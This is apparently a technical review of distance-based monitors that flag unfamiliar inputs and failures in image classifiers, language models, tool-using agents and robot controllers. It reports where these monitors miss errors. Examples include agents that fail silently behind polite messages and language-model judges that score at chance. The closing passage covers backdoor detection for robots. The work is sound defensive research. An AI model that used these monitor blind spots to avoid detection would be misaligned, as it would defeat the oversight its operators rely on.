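A network trained to tell cats from trucks can rely on fur and legs, so nothing in its training encourages it to encode what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Feature collapse occurs when a network maps different inputs to the same or nearly the same feature vector. No distance computed from those vectors can then be used to tell the inputs apart. This can happen even in a highly accurate network. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two small networks that are both about 99% accurate on the same data, although one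 gives the two classes strongly correlated feature vectors.

The effect can be extreme when all the training images are of one kind. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. Knowing that a picture is an X-ray does not help with diagnosis if every training picture is an X-ray. The paper proves that a network that keeps only the information it needs to predict the labels will keep none about the kind of image, assuming that the kind of image is independent of the features that determine the class. Real networks discard less of this information. If these networks had kept none, the monitor would have accepted about 95% of the digits.

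The proposed remedy adds a second network, pretrained on varied images and left unchanged. A nearest-neighbour monitor on this network's features first rejects images of the wrong kind, then an ordinary monitor on the classifier's features checks the rest. The shares of unfamiliar images accepted show that the two sets of features have different weaknesses.

| Features | Images of another kind | New classes of the same kind |
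|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned on the narrow data | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| Pretrained only | 0.9% | 79.7% |

The filter would therefore catch a digit among X-rays, but it would do little for an X-ray of an unknown disease.

### Training that keeps inputs apart

Other remedies change the training so that different inputs keep different feature vectors. Let h(x) be the feature vector of input x. The usual aim is a pair of positive limits a and b such that, for any two inputs,

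a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖.

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit stops a tiny change in the input from moving the feature vector far.

van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, add a penalty to the training loss. It depends on the gradient, which measures how strongly the network responds to small changes in the input. Their two-sided penalty discourages responses that are too weak as well as those that are too strong. They tested it on "two moons", a toy dataset of points forming two interlocking crescents. The network was certain on the crescents and uncertain elsewhere, as it should be. The results were significantly worse without the penalty, or with a one-sided penalty.

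*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) and *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) constrain the layers directly. Both use spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch any distance, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

Residual connections help keep different inputs apart. Suppose a layer turns x into x + g(x), where g multiplies distances by at most c < 1. The g terms can cancel at most a fraction c of the distance between two inputs, so the outputs are at least (1 − c)‖x − x′‖ apart. If c is 0.5, two inputs at a distance of 8 stay at least 4 apart after one layer and 0.5 apart after four. Without the residual connection, g could map both inputs to the same point and still satisfy this limit. This fits the results on two moons, where networks without residual connections failed to become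 uncertain away from the data. The guaranteed distance shrinks with every layer, so it may be too small to be useful in a deep network.

Two moons is a favourable test because the straight-line distance between two points in the plane is meaningful, but the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images is much less so. Brightening a photograph of a cat changes every pixel, and may move it further from the original than replacing the cat with a dog on the same background. A network that preserves such distances keeps differences that a classifier should ignore, which can cause false warnings. It also can't preserve all of them, because a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers and no continuous function can give every possible picture its own vector of 512 neuron values.

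These methods also require control over training. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers a method for networks that are already trained. The method checks for feature collapse using results on neural collapse, the tendency of each class's feature vectors to shrink towards their mean late in training.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) adds a loss term that preserves some spread within each class. Kueffner and colleagues' distance loss packs each class more tightly, yet it helped their monitor. The two findings are compatible because the effect of tighter packing depends on whether novel inputs move inwards with the known classes.

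Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that if there are no ties, a change in scores alters the AUROC by the share of familiar–novel pairs it moves into the right order minus the share it moves into the wrong order. Suppose a familiar image has a distance of 1.2 and a novel one 1.3. If a change reduces these to 0.9 and 0.8, both images look more typical, but the novel one now looks more typical than the familiar one. Wang and Xiao tested such changes by moving the feature vectors of new inputs towards the known classes, without retraining the network. One rule for moving them raised the AUROC on held-out data from the original source but consistently lowered it on other test collections.

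Another option is to move the stored vectors without changing the network. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) pulls extreme training vectors towards the centre, where most of the others are, and reports better detection on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This shrinks regions that outliers have made too large, but it cannot separate a dog from a cat if both have the same feature vector.

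### Distances in many dimensions

A novelty's features may differ from familiar ones in only a few directions out of hundreds. Suppose a layer has d independent Gaussian neurons, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared Euclidean distance between two familiar vectors then averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). A novelty shifted by 5 in one neuron adds 25 to that average, whatever the value of d.

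| Neurons | Average squared distance | Standard deviation | Effect of the novelty, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 40 | 80 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 64 | 0.4 |

When a novelty affects only one of 512 neurons, it changes the distance less than ordinary variation in the others does. Using the nearest training vector does not solve this, because all the training vectors are nearly the same distance from the new one, and the other 511 neurons mostly determine which is nearest.

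Real layers are less troublesome because their neurons are correlated and vary mainly in far fewer directions than there are neurons. The Mahalanobis distance loses some of this advantage because it divides by the variance in each direction, which makes every direction count equally. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with one that treats all neurons alike. This worsened the fit to familiar data but steadily improved detection of unfamiliar images.

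They also measured how much the irrelevant directions impair detection. For four ImageNet networks, they applied PCA to the feature vectors of familiar and unfamiliar images together and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 leading components, whichever worked best. This raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. An engineer cannot repeat this step without examples of the unfamiliar images, and the components that worked best for one collection of images made it harder to detect others. The relative Mahalanobis distance and *ViM*, which use only familiar data to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions, improved detection little or not at all on the two transformer networks.

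### Correct predictions at a long distance

Blur, noise or a change in lighting can move a feature vector out of its class's usual range without moving it towards another class. Suppose brightening an image raises both neuron values of the toy vector (0.40, 0.48) by 30%, to (0.52, 0.624). Its distance from class A's midpoint rises from 0.09 to 4.8, but its distance from class B is 25, so A is still the sensible label.

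In Guérin and colleagues' brightness test, the network's predictions were still correct for 80.4% of the images at a moderate setting. A monitor that rejected every image at that setting would discard about four correct predictions for each error it caught.

Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should be judged by the errors they catch. To support this, they simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs, which accepted every ordinary test image and rejected everything else. They tested it in 54 cases, using three datasets, each with two networks and nine collections of unusual images. In the 18 cases where the unusual images were novelties, the detector missed a median of more than 7% of the networks' errors. For the other collections, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

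A perfect novelty detector still misses the network's mistakes on familiar images, and the share of errors it misses depends on how many novelties the test contains. Suppose a network with 93.7% accuracy on familiar images receives 10,000 of them and 10,000 novelties, and every novelty counts as an error. The detector misses 630 of 10,630 errors, or 6%. With 100 novelties, it would miss 630 of 730, or 86%. When novelties are rare, detecting unusual inputs is a much worse substitute for detecting errors than the published figure suggests.

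Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out at detecting unusual inputs. When they rebuilt a version of it without the training images that the network had misclassified, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%. The gain was small but consistent across the 54 cases.

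The best argument against judging a monitor by the network's errors is that a correct prediction can be lucky. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes discarding a prediction whenever the features it should rely on are missing from the hidden layers, even if the output looks confident. Dario and colleagues define a network's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. An extremely bright photograph could then be out of scope even if the network labels it correctly, because the network gets most such photographs wrong. This seems the better standard for a safety monitor, although someone has to decide which inputs belong together and what accuracy is acceptable.

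Scores that researchers have tested only on natural inputs give no assurance against deliberate manipulation.

### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

A distance measures how far an input's features are from those seen in training, but the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the score can remove this mismatch, because the best score depends on which kinds of novel input appear.

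In one of their examples, which has a single dimension, familiar values follow a Gaussian distribution around 0 and novel values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Measuring distance from 0, the true centre of the familiar values, gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Measuring it from a point far to the left gives 92.1%, although that point describes the familiar values very badly. If the novel values were centred on −2 instead, the AUROC would stay at 85.5% for the distance from 0 but drop to 7.9% for the distance from the far-left point. Choosing the better reference point therefore requires knowing where the novel values are.

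To estimate how well any distance could separate familiar from unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on feature vectors from both. Even with features from the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on images from similar classes was more than 5 points short of perfect. They call the remaining error irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might do better, but an ordinary monitor has no unfamiliar examples to train on.

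They tested several popular remedies as well:

- Combining distances with softmax scores did not consistently beat using either alone.
- Training a network to be unsure about sample outliers lowered its accuracy on altered images by over 10%.
- An extra class for "anything else" worked only for novelties similar to the examples in it. A network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, could place bottles and cans there but not hamsters and mice.

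The problem persists in newer networks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests networks on novel images taken from within ImageNet's own validation set. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, every ordinary classifier accepted most of the novel ones, whichever score it used. Normalised Mahalanobis distances were the best scores for six of eight networks, but by only two or three points.

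Some apparent failures of distance scores are faults in the test. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds directly to Li and colleagues and presents his findings as complementary. He first measured an AUROC of 32.6% on a collection of documents, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The network had been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar class, so the monitor correctly scored it as typical. When he removed the class from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

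Such faults do not explain the general weakness, however. Balachandran's check for them flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of datasets, and he attributes that result to the pair being hard. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier with access to the labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without labels matched it. The information needed to separate the inputs was present, but a distance fitted to familiar data did not capture it, which supports Li and colleagues' argument.

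The argument against softmax scores has less force if the monitor's job is to catch errors. One criticism is that these scores flag familiar photographs that contain several objects, but a network may well be more likely to mislabel those photographs, so the warnings could be justified. An imperfect score can also be useful if it catches some errors without too many false warnings. The criticism is most serious for new kinds of input that resemble a known class.

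### Comparing with past errors

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2023), in *SENA*, use the network's mistakes in training to decide how far is too far. Their monitor, also called SENA, takes these steps for each class:

1. Collect the feature vectors of all training images of the class, and separate those that the network labelled correctly from those it got wrong.
2. Estimate how densely the correct vectors are packed and keep only those in the densest areas, about 10% of the training set. This discards outliers.
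3. Calculate the Euclidean distances among the kept vectors, and between them and the vectors of the errors.
4. Find the range where the two sets of distances overlap, and set the threshold to the mean plus one standard deviation of the distances in it.

Suppose the distances among correct vectors are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the distances to errors are 3.5, 4.5, 6 and 7. The two sets overlap from 3.5 to 5, and only 4 and 4.5 lie strictly between those limits, which gives a threshold of 4.25 + 0.25 = 4.5. During use, the monitor averages the distances from a new vector to the kept vectors of the predicted class and warns if the average exceeds the threshold.

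The stored errors for "cat" are cats that the network called something else. But when the network predicts "cat", the relevant errors are inputs from other classes, such as dogs, that it called cats. Wu and colleagues' boxes for wrong behaviour use this second kind of error, which seems the better match.

Ferreira and colleagues counted wrong predictions as the errors to catch and allowed no tuning on test data. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for random warnings. In the notation of true and false positives and negatives,

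MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The hypothetical monitor that caught 80 of 100 errors with 45 false warnings has an MCC of 0.68. Averaging Ferreira and colleagues' individual results gives the following.

| Test images | Boxes | SENA | Softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelties (16 tests) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Altered images (16 tests) | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

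SENA did no better than the plain boxes on novelties and did worse on images altered by blur, rotation and similar changes. Both gave a great many false warnings on the altered images. The softmax and energy scores gave fewer but missed many errors. They may have been at a disadvantage because their thresholds came from the training images, where errors are rare.

The feature vectors of some misclassified training images were closer to those of correctly classified images than some of the latter were to each other. A distance threshold can't reject those errors without also rejecting correct predictions. Past errors therefore help to place the threshold but don't remove the overlap.

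### Distances from different classes and layers

Equal distances can mean different things in different classes, partly because classes can have different numbers of training images. A larger sample usually contains more extreme values, which make the box wider. If a neuron's values are Gaussian, the half-width of a box averages 2.5 standard deviations with 100 training images and 3.9 with 10,000. A vector four standard deviations from the centre would score about 1.6 in the smaller class and 1.04 in the larger one.

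A Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance matrix avoids this but creates another difference. Suppose a neuron has a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 3 in another, equally large class. The shared variance is 5, so a threshold of two shared standard deviations lies 4.47 from each mean. It rejects about 14% of correct vectors in the wide class and practically none in the narrow one. A novelty at a distance of 4 from the narrow class's mean would pass, even though that is four of the class's own standard deviations.

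Wang and Xiao show that when all classes share one scale, ranking normalised vectors by distance from the class centres gives the same order as ranking them by angle. The two rankings can differ when each class has its own scale, which can change which inputs look most unusual.

Calibrating each class separately can limit false warnings to the same share of correct predictions in every class, such as 5%, but it does not make the warnings equally trustworthy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 "cat" predictions are wrong, compared with 10 of 1,000 "truck" predictions, and the monitor catches half the errors in each class. At the 5% rate, about 53% of the cat warnings would point to real errors, but only 9% of the truck warnings would.

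Layers also differ in scale. For Gaussian features, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar vector from its own class mean averages d, the number of neurons, with a standard deviation of √(2d). That is 40 ± 9 in a layer of 40 neurons and 512 ± 32 in a layer of 512. If a monitor adds the two squared distances without rescaling them, a shift of three standard deviations in the small layer (about 27) is smaller than one standard deviation in the large layer (32).

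Subtracting each layer's average distance on a calibration set and dividing by the standard deviation puts the distances on one scale. The designer must still decide how much weight to give each layer, and Yahiaoui and colleagues' results with earlier layers suggest that no single weighting suits every threat.

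## Do distance scores work for language models and robots?

A distance score for an image classifier compares one feature vector with the training vectors of the predicted class. A language model's paragraph or a robot's completed task has no such class, because it isn't chosen from a fixed list of labels. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a vocabulary of many thousands, and a robot controller picks a new movement at every moment.

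The designer of a monitor therefore has to decide what counts as typical, such as the model's training texts, its correct answers, or a robot's successful runs.

The monitor also gets a new score at every step and has to combine the scores. Suppose the five tokens of one answer have distances of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, while those of another all have a distance of 2. Both answers average 2, but their maximums are 6 and 2, so the maximum shows a single bad step that the average can hide. However, the maximum tends to rise with length, because a longer run has more chances to include an odd step. If 1% of normal steps exceed a threshold and the steps are independent, 63% of normal runs with 100 steps will trigger at least one warning.

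### Withholding summaries and translations

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) used Mahalanobis distances to decide when a model should withhold its output. The models had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The researchers averaged the encoder's last-layer vectors over all input tokens to get one input vector, and the decoder's over all output tokens to get one output vector. They fitted one Gaussian to the training inputs and another to the human-written outputs, rather than one to each class.

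They also adapted the relative distance, which subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian, here fitted to a broad collection of web text. A negative score means that a text looks more like the training data than like general web text.

For text, the natural baseline is perplexity, the counterpart of the softmax score. Perplexity is high when the model gave its own tokens low probabilities. Ren and colleagues took a model trained to summarise BBC news and tested it on articles and conversations from other sources. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for distinguishing these from BBC articles.

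| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 42.4 | 66.5 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Input, Mahalanobis | 65.1 | 79.9 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Input, relative | 82.8 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Output, Mahalanobis | 94.4 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Output, relative | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

Perplexity did worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles because the model tended to assign higher probabilities to its summaries of these articles than to its summaries of BBC articles. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that can be very probable but is useless as a summary.

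The distances failed to identify one test collection as unusual. For an English–French translation model, the relative distance of the output had an AUROC of only 35.5% for legal texts, which shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test collection did. But the model translated legal texts very well, so a monitor would be right to accept them even though they were unusual inputs.

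Ren and colleagues measured the second by having people rate summaries from four sources from 1 to 5. They compared each score with the ratings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Score | BBC only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Output, relative distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

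Among BBC articles, the distance was almost unrelated to summary quality. Its advantage on the mixture probably comes mostly from separating articles by source, since the model did worse on some sources than on others. For translation, the relative distance of the input did worse than perplexity even on the mixture (0.195 compared with 0.286), though combining the two gave 0.361.

The combined score is the sum of a summary's percentile ranks for perplexity and distance. For example, a summary with a higher perplexity than 60% of the others and a higher distance than 90% of them scores 150. The system withholds the summaries with the highest scores. As it withheld more, it removed the summaries of Reddit stories and chat dialogues first, and it kept nearly all the CNN and BBC summaries until it was withholding 30% of all summaries.

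### Scoring every token

A general-purpose chat model has no narrow training set to serve as a reference. Its training data is enormous and usually secret, and the model may perform badly on parts of it. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the model's own good answers as the reference. The researchers had the model answer questions with known answers, then fitted a Gaussian in each layer to the tokens of the correct responses. For tasks such as summarising, where answers aren't simply right or wrong, they kept responses that scored above 0.3 on an automatic measure of agreement with a reference text.

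For a new answer, the method computes the Mahalanobis distance of every token in every layer and averages over the tokens. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this on two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. They measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if withholding answers by score is no better than withholding them at random, and 1 if it always removes the worst answers first.

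Distances that used a single vector for the whole answer had ratios near or below zero on almost all of the eleven datasets. This is consistent with the earlier success with summaries, which was in recognising unfamiliar sources. The new test measures how well distances identify wrong answers to one kind of question, and the near-zero correlation on BBC articles had already suggested that whole-text distances are poor at this.

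Scoring each token separately usually worked better, most often in the middle layers. Building the reference only from correct answers was essential. This raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on medical questions and on TruthfulQA, whose questions often lead models to repeat popular misconceptions.

The method's final version combines distance with supervised training. A linear regression, trained on answers of known quality, uses the distances from all layers to predict how bad an answer is. Another version also gives the regression the probability of the whole answer. The next table compares both versions, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with that probability alone and with SAPLMA, a small network trained directly on the hidden layer to predict whether an answer is true.

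| Questions | Probability | SAPLMA | Relative distances | Distances and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.112 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| CoQA (reading) | 0.450 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.582 | 0.388 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.687 | 0.522 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.380 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

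Even after the regression, the distances did worse than plain probability on four of the six sets. With the probability added, the method did better than plain probability on four, so the two carry different information. Converting the hidden layers to distances first also worked better than using them directly, as SAPLMA does, on every set except TriviaQA.

The regression is less reliable on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on all the datasets except TruthfulQA and then tested it on TruthfulQA, the combined version fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below probability alone. SAPLMA fell to 0.009. A more cautious mixture did better, at 0.283. It combines the finished distance score with the probability instead of feeding both into the regression. Someone who doesn't know what users will ask should probably use this mixture or the probability alone.

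The main practical advantage of the two combined methods is their speed. They add 5% to 8% to the model's response time, whereas methods that generate several answers and compare them add 315% to 700%.

Newer papers measure distance from different reference sets. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) measures two Mahalanobis distances for each token, one to the features of correct predictions and one to those of incorrect predictions. A token from a correct answer should be close to the first group and far from the second. A trained calibrator then combines both distances with the model's confidence. The method resembles Wu and colleagues' boxes for wrong behaviour, and both need examples of past mistakes.

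*ROT* (2026) needs no stored answers at all, because its reference is the current input. It monitors models that answer questions about pictures, and compares the hidden-layer vector of each new token with one vector for the text and one for the picture. The score is

E = (1 − S_T) + (1 − S_V),

where S_T and S_V are the cosine similarities to the text and picture vectors, which are 1 when two vectors point the same way. With similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, E is 0.6. A high value triggers a correction to the hidden layer, but the paper presents it only as a sign of risk, not as proof that the model is making something up.

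*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) criticises the usual practice of judging token scores by their AUROC over all tokens. It cites a finding that the first token of an invented passage is much easier to detect (AUROC near 80%) than the tokens that follow it (near 50%), so a monitor can have a mediocre overall AUROC and still warn in time. The paper instead measures how long a monitor takes to react after the passage begins, at a fixed rate of false alarms. This delay matters even more for systems that act, such as robots.

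### Agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, such as a booking system. It can fail silently by stopping too early with a polite, fluent message. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a distance monitor for such failures and compared it with crude rules such as counting the agent's steps.

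Their monitor reads the feature vector just before each action. From successful runs, it stores the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of every neuron i. The score of a step with neuron values hᵢ is

z = √(average over all neurons of ((hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²).

If one of two neurons is one standard deviation from its mean and the other is three, z is √((1 + 9) / 2) ≈ 2.24. In a large layer, a single neuron hardly changes this average, but it can determine Kueffner and colleagues' maximum. For example, if one neuron in a layer of 4,096 is ten standard deviations from its mean and all the others are one, z is only 1.01.

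A run's score is its highest step score. The monitor warns if this score exceeds a quantile of the scores of trusted runs, chosen so that about 10% of successful runs trigger a warning. Naagarajan and Streif call the method label-free because it needs no examples of failure. However, someone must still know which runs succeeded, and a company may not learn that until customers have had time to complain.

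The main test ran a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. A run succeeds if it leaves the database in the right state. Of the 660 runs, 64 were trusted successes. The table shows the AUROC for detecting failures, in percent.

| Score | All runs | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-layer distance | 78.7 | 78.3 | 79.4 |
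| Number of steps | 71.6 | 76.9 | 58.5 |
| Length of transcript | 64.0 | 74.0 | 45.6 |
| Distance between texts | 55.1 | 69.4 | 61.2 |
| Another language model as judge | 43.3 | 41.7 | 52.1 |

The distance was the best score, but on the airline tasks it was hardly better than counting steps. Its advantage was mainly on the shop tasks, where failing runs were not longer than successful ones. Transcript length also explains part of the overall result, since a maximum over more steps tends to be higher. A statistical correction for length lowered the AUROC to 67.9%.

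It fell further, to 62.4% (uncertainty range 52% to 72%), for failures in which no tool had returned an error. Naagarajan and Streif call this the honest figure for failures with no surface sign. It is better than guessing, but too low to rely on.

The judge's failure matters because asking another model whether a run succeeded is the most common way to monitor agents. The judge labeled 99% of the runs as failures. The table instead ranks runs by the probability the judge assigned to failure, but this ranking still did no better than chance. A successful run and an abandoned one can end with the same handover to a human, and only the database shows the difference.

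Most other models had too few successes on τ-bench to serve as a reference, so Naagarajan and Streif tested these models on easier calculation tasks. On school maths problems, the distance reached 73.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 80.9% for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 57.9% and 63.2% for the distance between texts. For Mistral-Small-24B it was slightly lower, at 63% against 67% for the distance between texts. These are all open models of modest size, and a stronger agent's failures may look more like successes.

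The step scores were poor at showing where a run went wrong. The step with the highest distance matched the labelled step in 12% of the failed shop runs, while the last step matched it in 96%. This is partly because of how the runs were labelled. Replaying them found a step that made the goal unreachable in only 66 of 596 failures. For the rest, the label by convention marks the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always the last one.

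Low precision is a more serious problem. If the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of successful runs, 25% of its warnings would be correct when one run in twenty failed, but only 6% when one in a hundred did. (These figures imply that the monitor catches about 63% of failures.) Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the score to rank runs for human review.

### A separate threshold for each moment

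A reviewer can read an agent's transcript later, but a warning that a robot is about to drop a plate must come immediately. Vision-language-action models control a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", into movements. Their distance scores change during a task even when nothing is wrong. For example, grasping an object may always produce higher scores than moving an empty arm. A fixed threshold high enough to accept normal grasping could miss a failure during a phase when scores are normally lower.

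Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use a threshold that varies over time,

ζ_t = μ_t + b_t,

where μ_t is the average score of successful runs at time t and b_t is a margin. The thresholds form a band over the whole run. The method, functional conformal prediction, extends conformal calibration from single predictions to complete curves. It limits the probability that a successful run will cross the band at any point, provided the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs.

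Here is one way to build such a band, using an invented example. Suppose a task has three phases, and a first set of successful runs gives these averages and standard deviations.

| | Reach | Grasp | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Threshold | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Each of 19 further successful runs provides one number, the most standard deviations by which its score exceeded the phase average in any phase. With a limit of 10% on false warnings, the conformal rule takes the 18th smallest of these numbers. If it is 2, the threshold for each phase is two standard deviations above that phase's average. A score of 0.7 is then acceptable during grasping but triggers a warning during placing. A fixed threshold of 1.0 would have accepted it in both phases.

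The guarantee applies to the whole run because each run is reduced to one number. A simpler option is to set a separate threshold at each moment, using a quantile of the scores at that moment. If 5% of successful runs exceed the threshold at each of 20 independent moments, 64% of successful runs will exceed it at least once. Scores at neighbouring moments are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

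*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) considers both options and three ways to measure time. The thresholds can depend on the number of steps taken, the fraction of the run completed, or which of several stages the run has reached. The last two make slow and fast runs comparable. However, the length of a robot's run isn't known until it ends, so in live use the fraction has to be based on an expected or maximum length.

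Their monitor has two scores, each with its own thresholds, and warns if either is too high. One estimates the risk from the current camera image. The other predicts the situation that the proposed movements would create and estimates its risk, so the monitor can warn before the robot moves. Using two scores gives earlier warnings but weakens the guarantee on false warnings. If each score gives false warnings in at most 10% of successful runs, the two together could give them in up to 20%.

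As with single predictions, the guarantee covers only false warnings. It no longer holds if a new task runs on different timing or produces higher scores throughout.

### Distances and scores learned from failures

The band works with any score, such as a distance from typical feature vectors or the output of a detector trained on labelled successes and failures. Park and colleagues tested both kinds on the same robot controllers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs accepted. Guessing gives 50%. In each cell, the first number is for tasks that appeared in the detector's training data and the second is for new tasks.

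| Controller and test | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | SAFE-MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 67.0 / 51.3 | 75.8 / 63.9 | 82.3 / 77.5 | 85.2 / 83.4 |
| π₀, simulated | 78.8 / 63.4 | 58.0 / 62.3 | 87.0 / 80.1 | 88.5 / 89.2 |
| π₀.₅, simulated | 63.7 / 61.1 | 53.5 / 70.4 | 78.8 / 64.1 | 85.6 / 71.3 |
| π₀.₅, real robot, cubes | 68.3 / 68.1 | 67.4 / 65.8 | 99.2 / 79.7 | 96.6 / 91.4 |
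| π₀.₅, real robot, kitchen | 77.9 / 63.0 | 69.3 / 64.4 | 78.4 / 87.8 | 96.8 / 97.2 |

The learned detector Hide-and-Seek, Park and colleagues' own method, beat both distances in all ten comparisons. SAFE-MLP, the other learned detector, beat both in nine. Park and colleagues also gave the distances feature vectors from failed runs, so a lack of information does not explain their worse results.

The learned detectors differ in how they use the labels. SAFE treats every step of a failed run as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. Hide-and-Seek assumes only that a failed run contains at least one bad step. Its main training loss for a pair of runs is

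max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run),

where m is the desired gap. With m = 1 and highest scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the two scores further apart. A second loss raises the scores after the sharpest jump in a failed run above those before it, so that the warning comes near the start of the trouble.

Labels alone do not explain the advantage. SAFE-LSTM, a version of SAFE with a different network, used the same labels but did worse than the better of the two distances in six of the ten comparisons.

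Liu and colleagues found more even results when they compared SAFE with scores that measure departure from successful runs, though they did not include a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance. Their measure gives more credit to early warnings, so catching a failure 40% of the way through a run counts as 0.6 of a success. By this measure, the better version of SAFE beat the best of those scores for three controllers, narrowly in one case, and lost clearly for the fourth (0.589 compared with 0.667). Liu and colleagues' own detector, which like SAFE was trained on failures, came first for all four.

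Ranking scores by accuracy alone, without considering how early their warnings come, can reverse their order. For OpenVLA, a score called FIPER, which combines unfamiliar observations with uncertainty about the next action, had the highest balanced accuracy at 80.8%. But its warnings came on average 81% of the way through a failed run (counting missed failures as 100%), when the damage may already be done.

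Results also vary between studies. In Park and colleagues' test with OpenVLA, SAFE-MLP had a balanced accuracy of 82% on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones. Its balanced accuracy was 69% in Liu and colleagues' test with the same controller and benchmark. The studies used different recorded runs and different limits on false warnings, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

In the agent study, by contrast, a detector trained on failure labels ranked runs less accurately than the plain distance from successful runs did. Using those labels to tune the weights of a combined score raised its AUROC only from 85.9% to 86.2%. A simple detector may not have been able to use the labels as well as a network that reads the whole sequence, but nobody has tested Hide-and-Seek's approach on those agents.

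Distance scores have the most trouble with new tasks, because an unfamiliar task can look as unusual as a failure. *TMT* (2026) tests methods for detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a robot pursue an attacker's goal. One method, Deep SVDD, learns a representation of normal runs and measures the distance from its centre. When its reference included normal runs of every task, it caught 62% of the attacked runs and rejected 4% of the normal ones. When the reference covered only three of the ten tasks, it caught 43% of the attacked runs on the other seven and rejected 43% of the normal ones, which is no better than warning at random.
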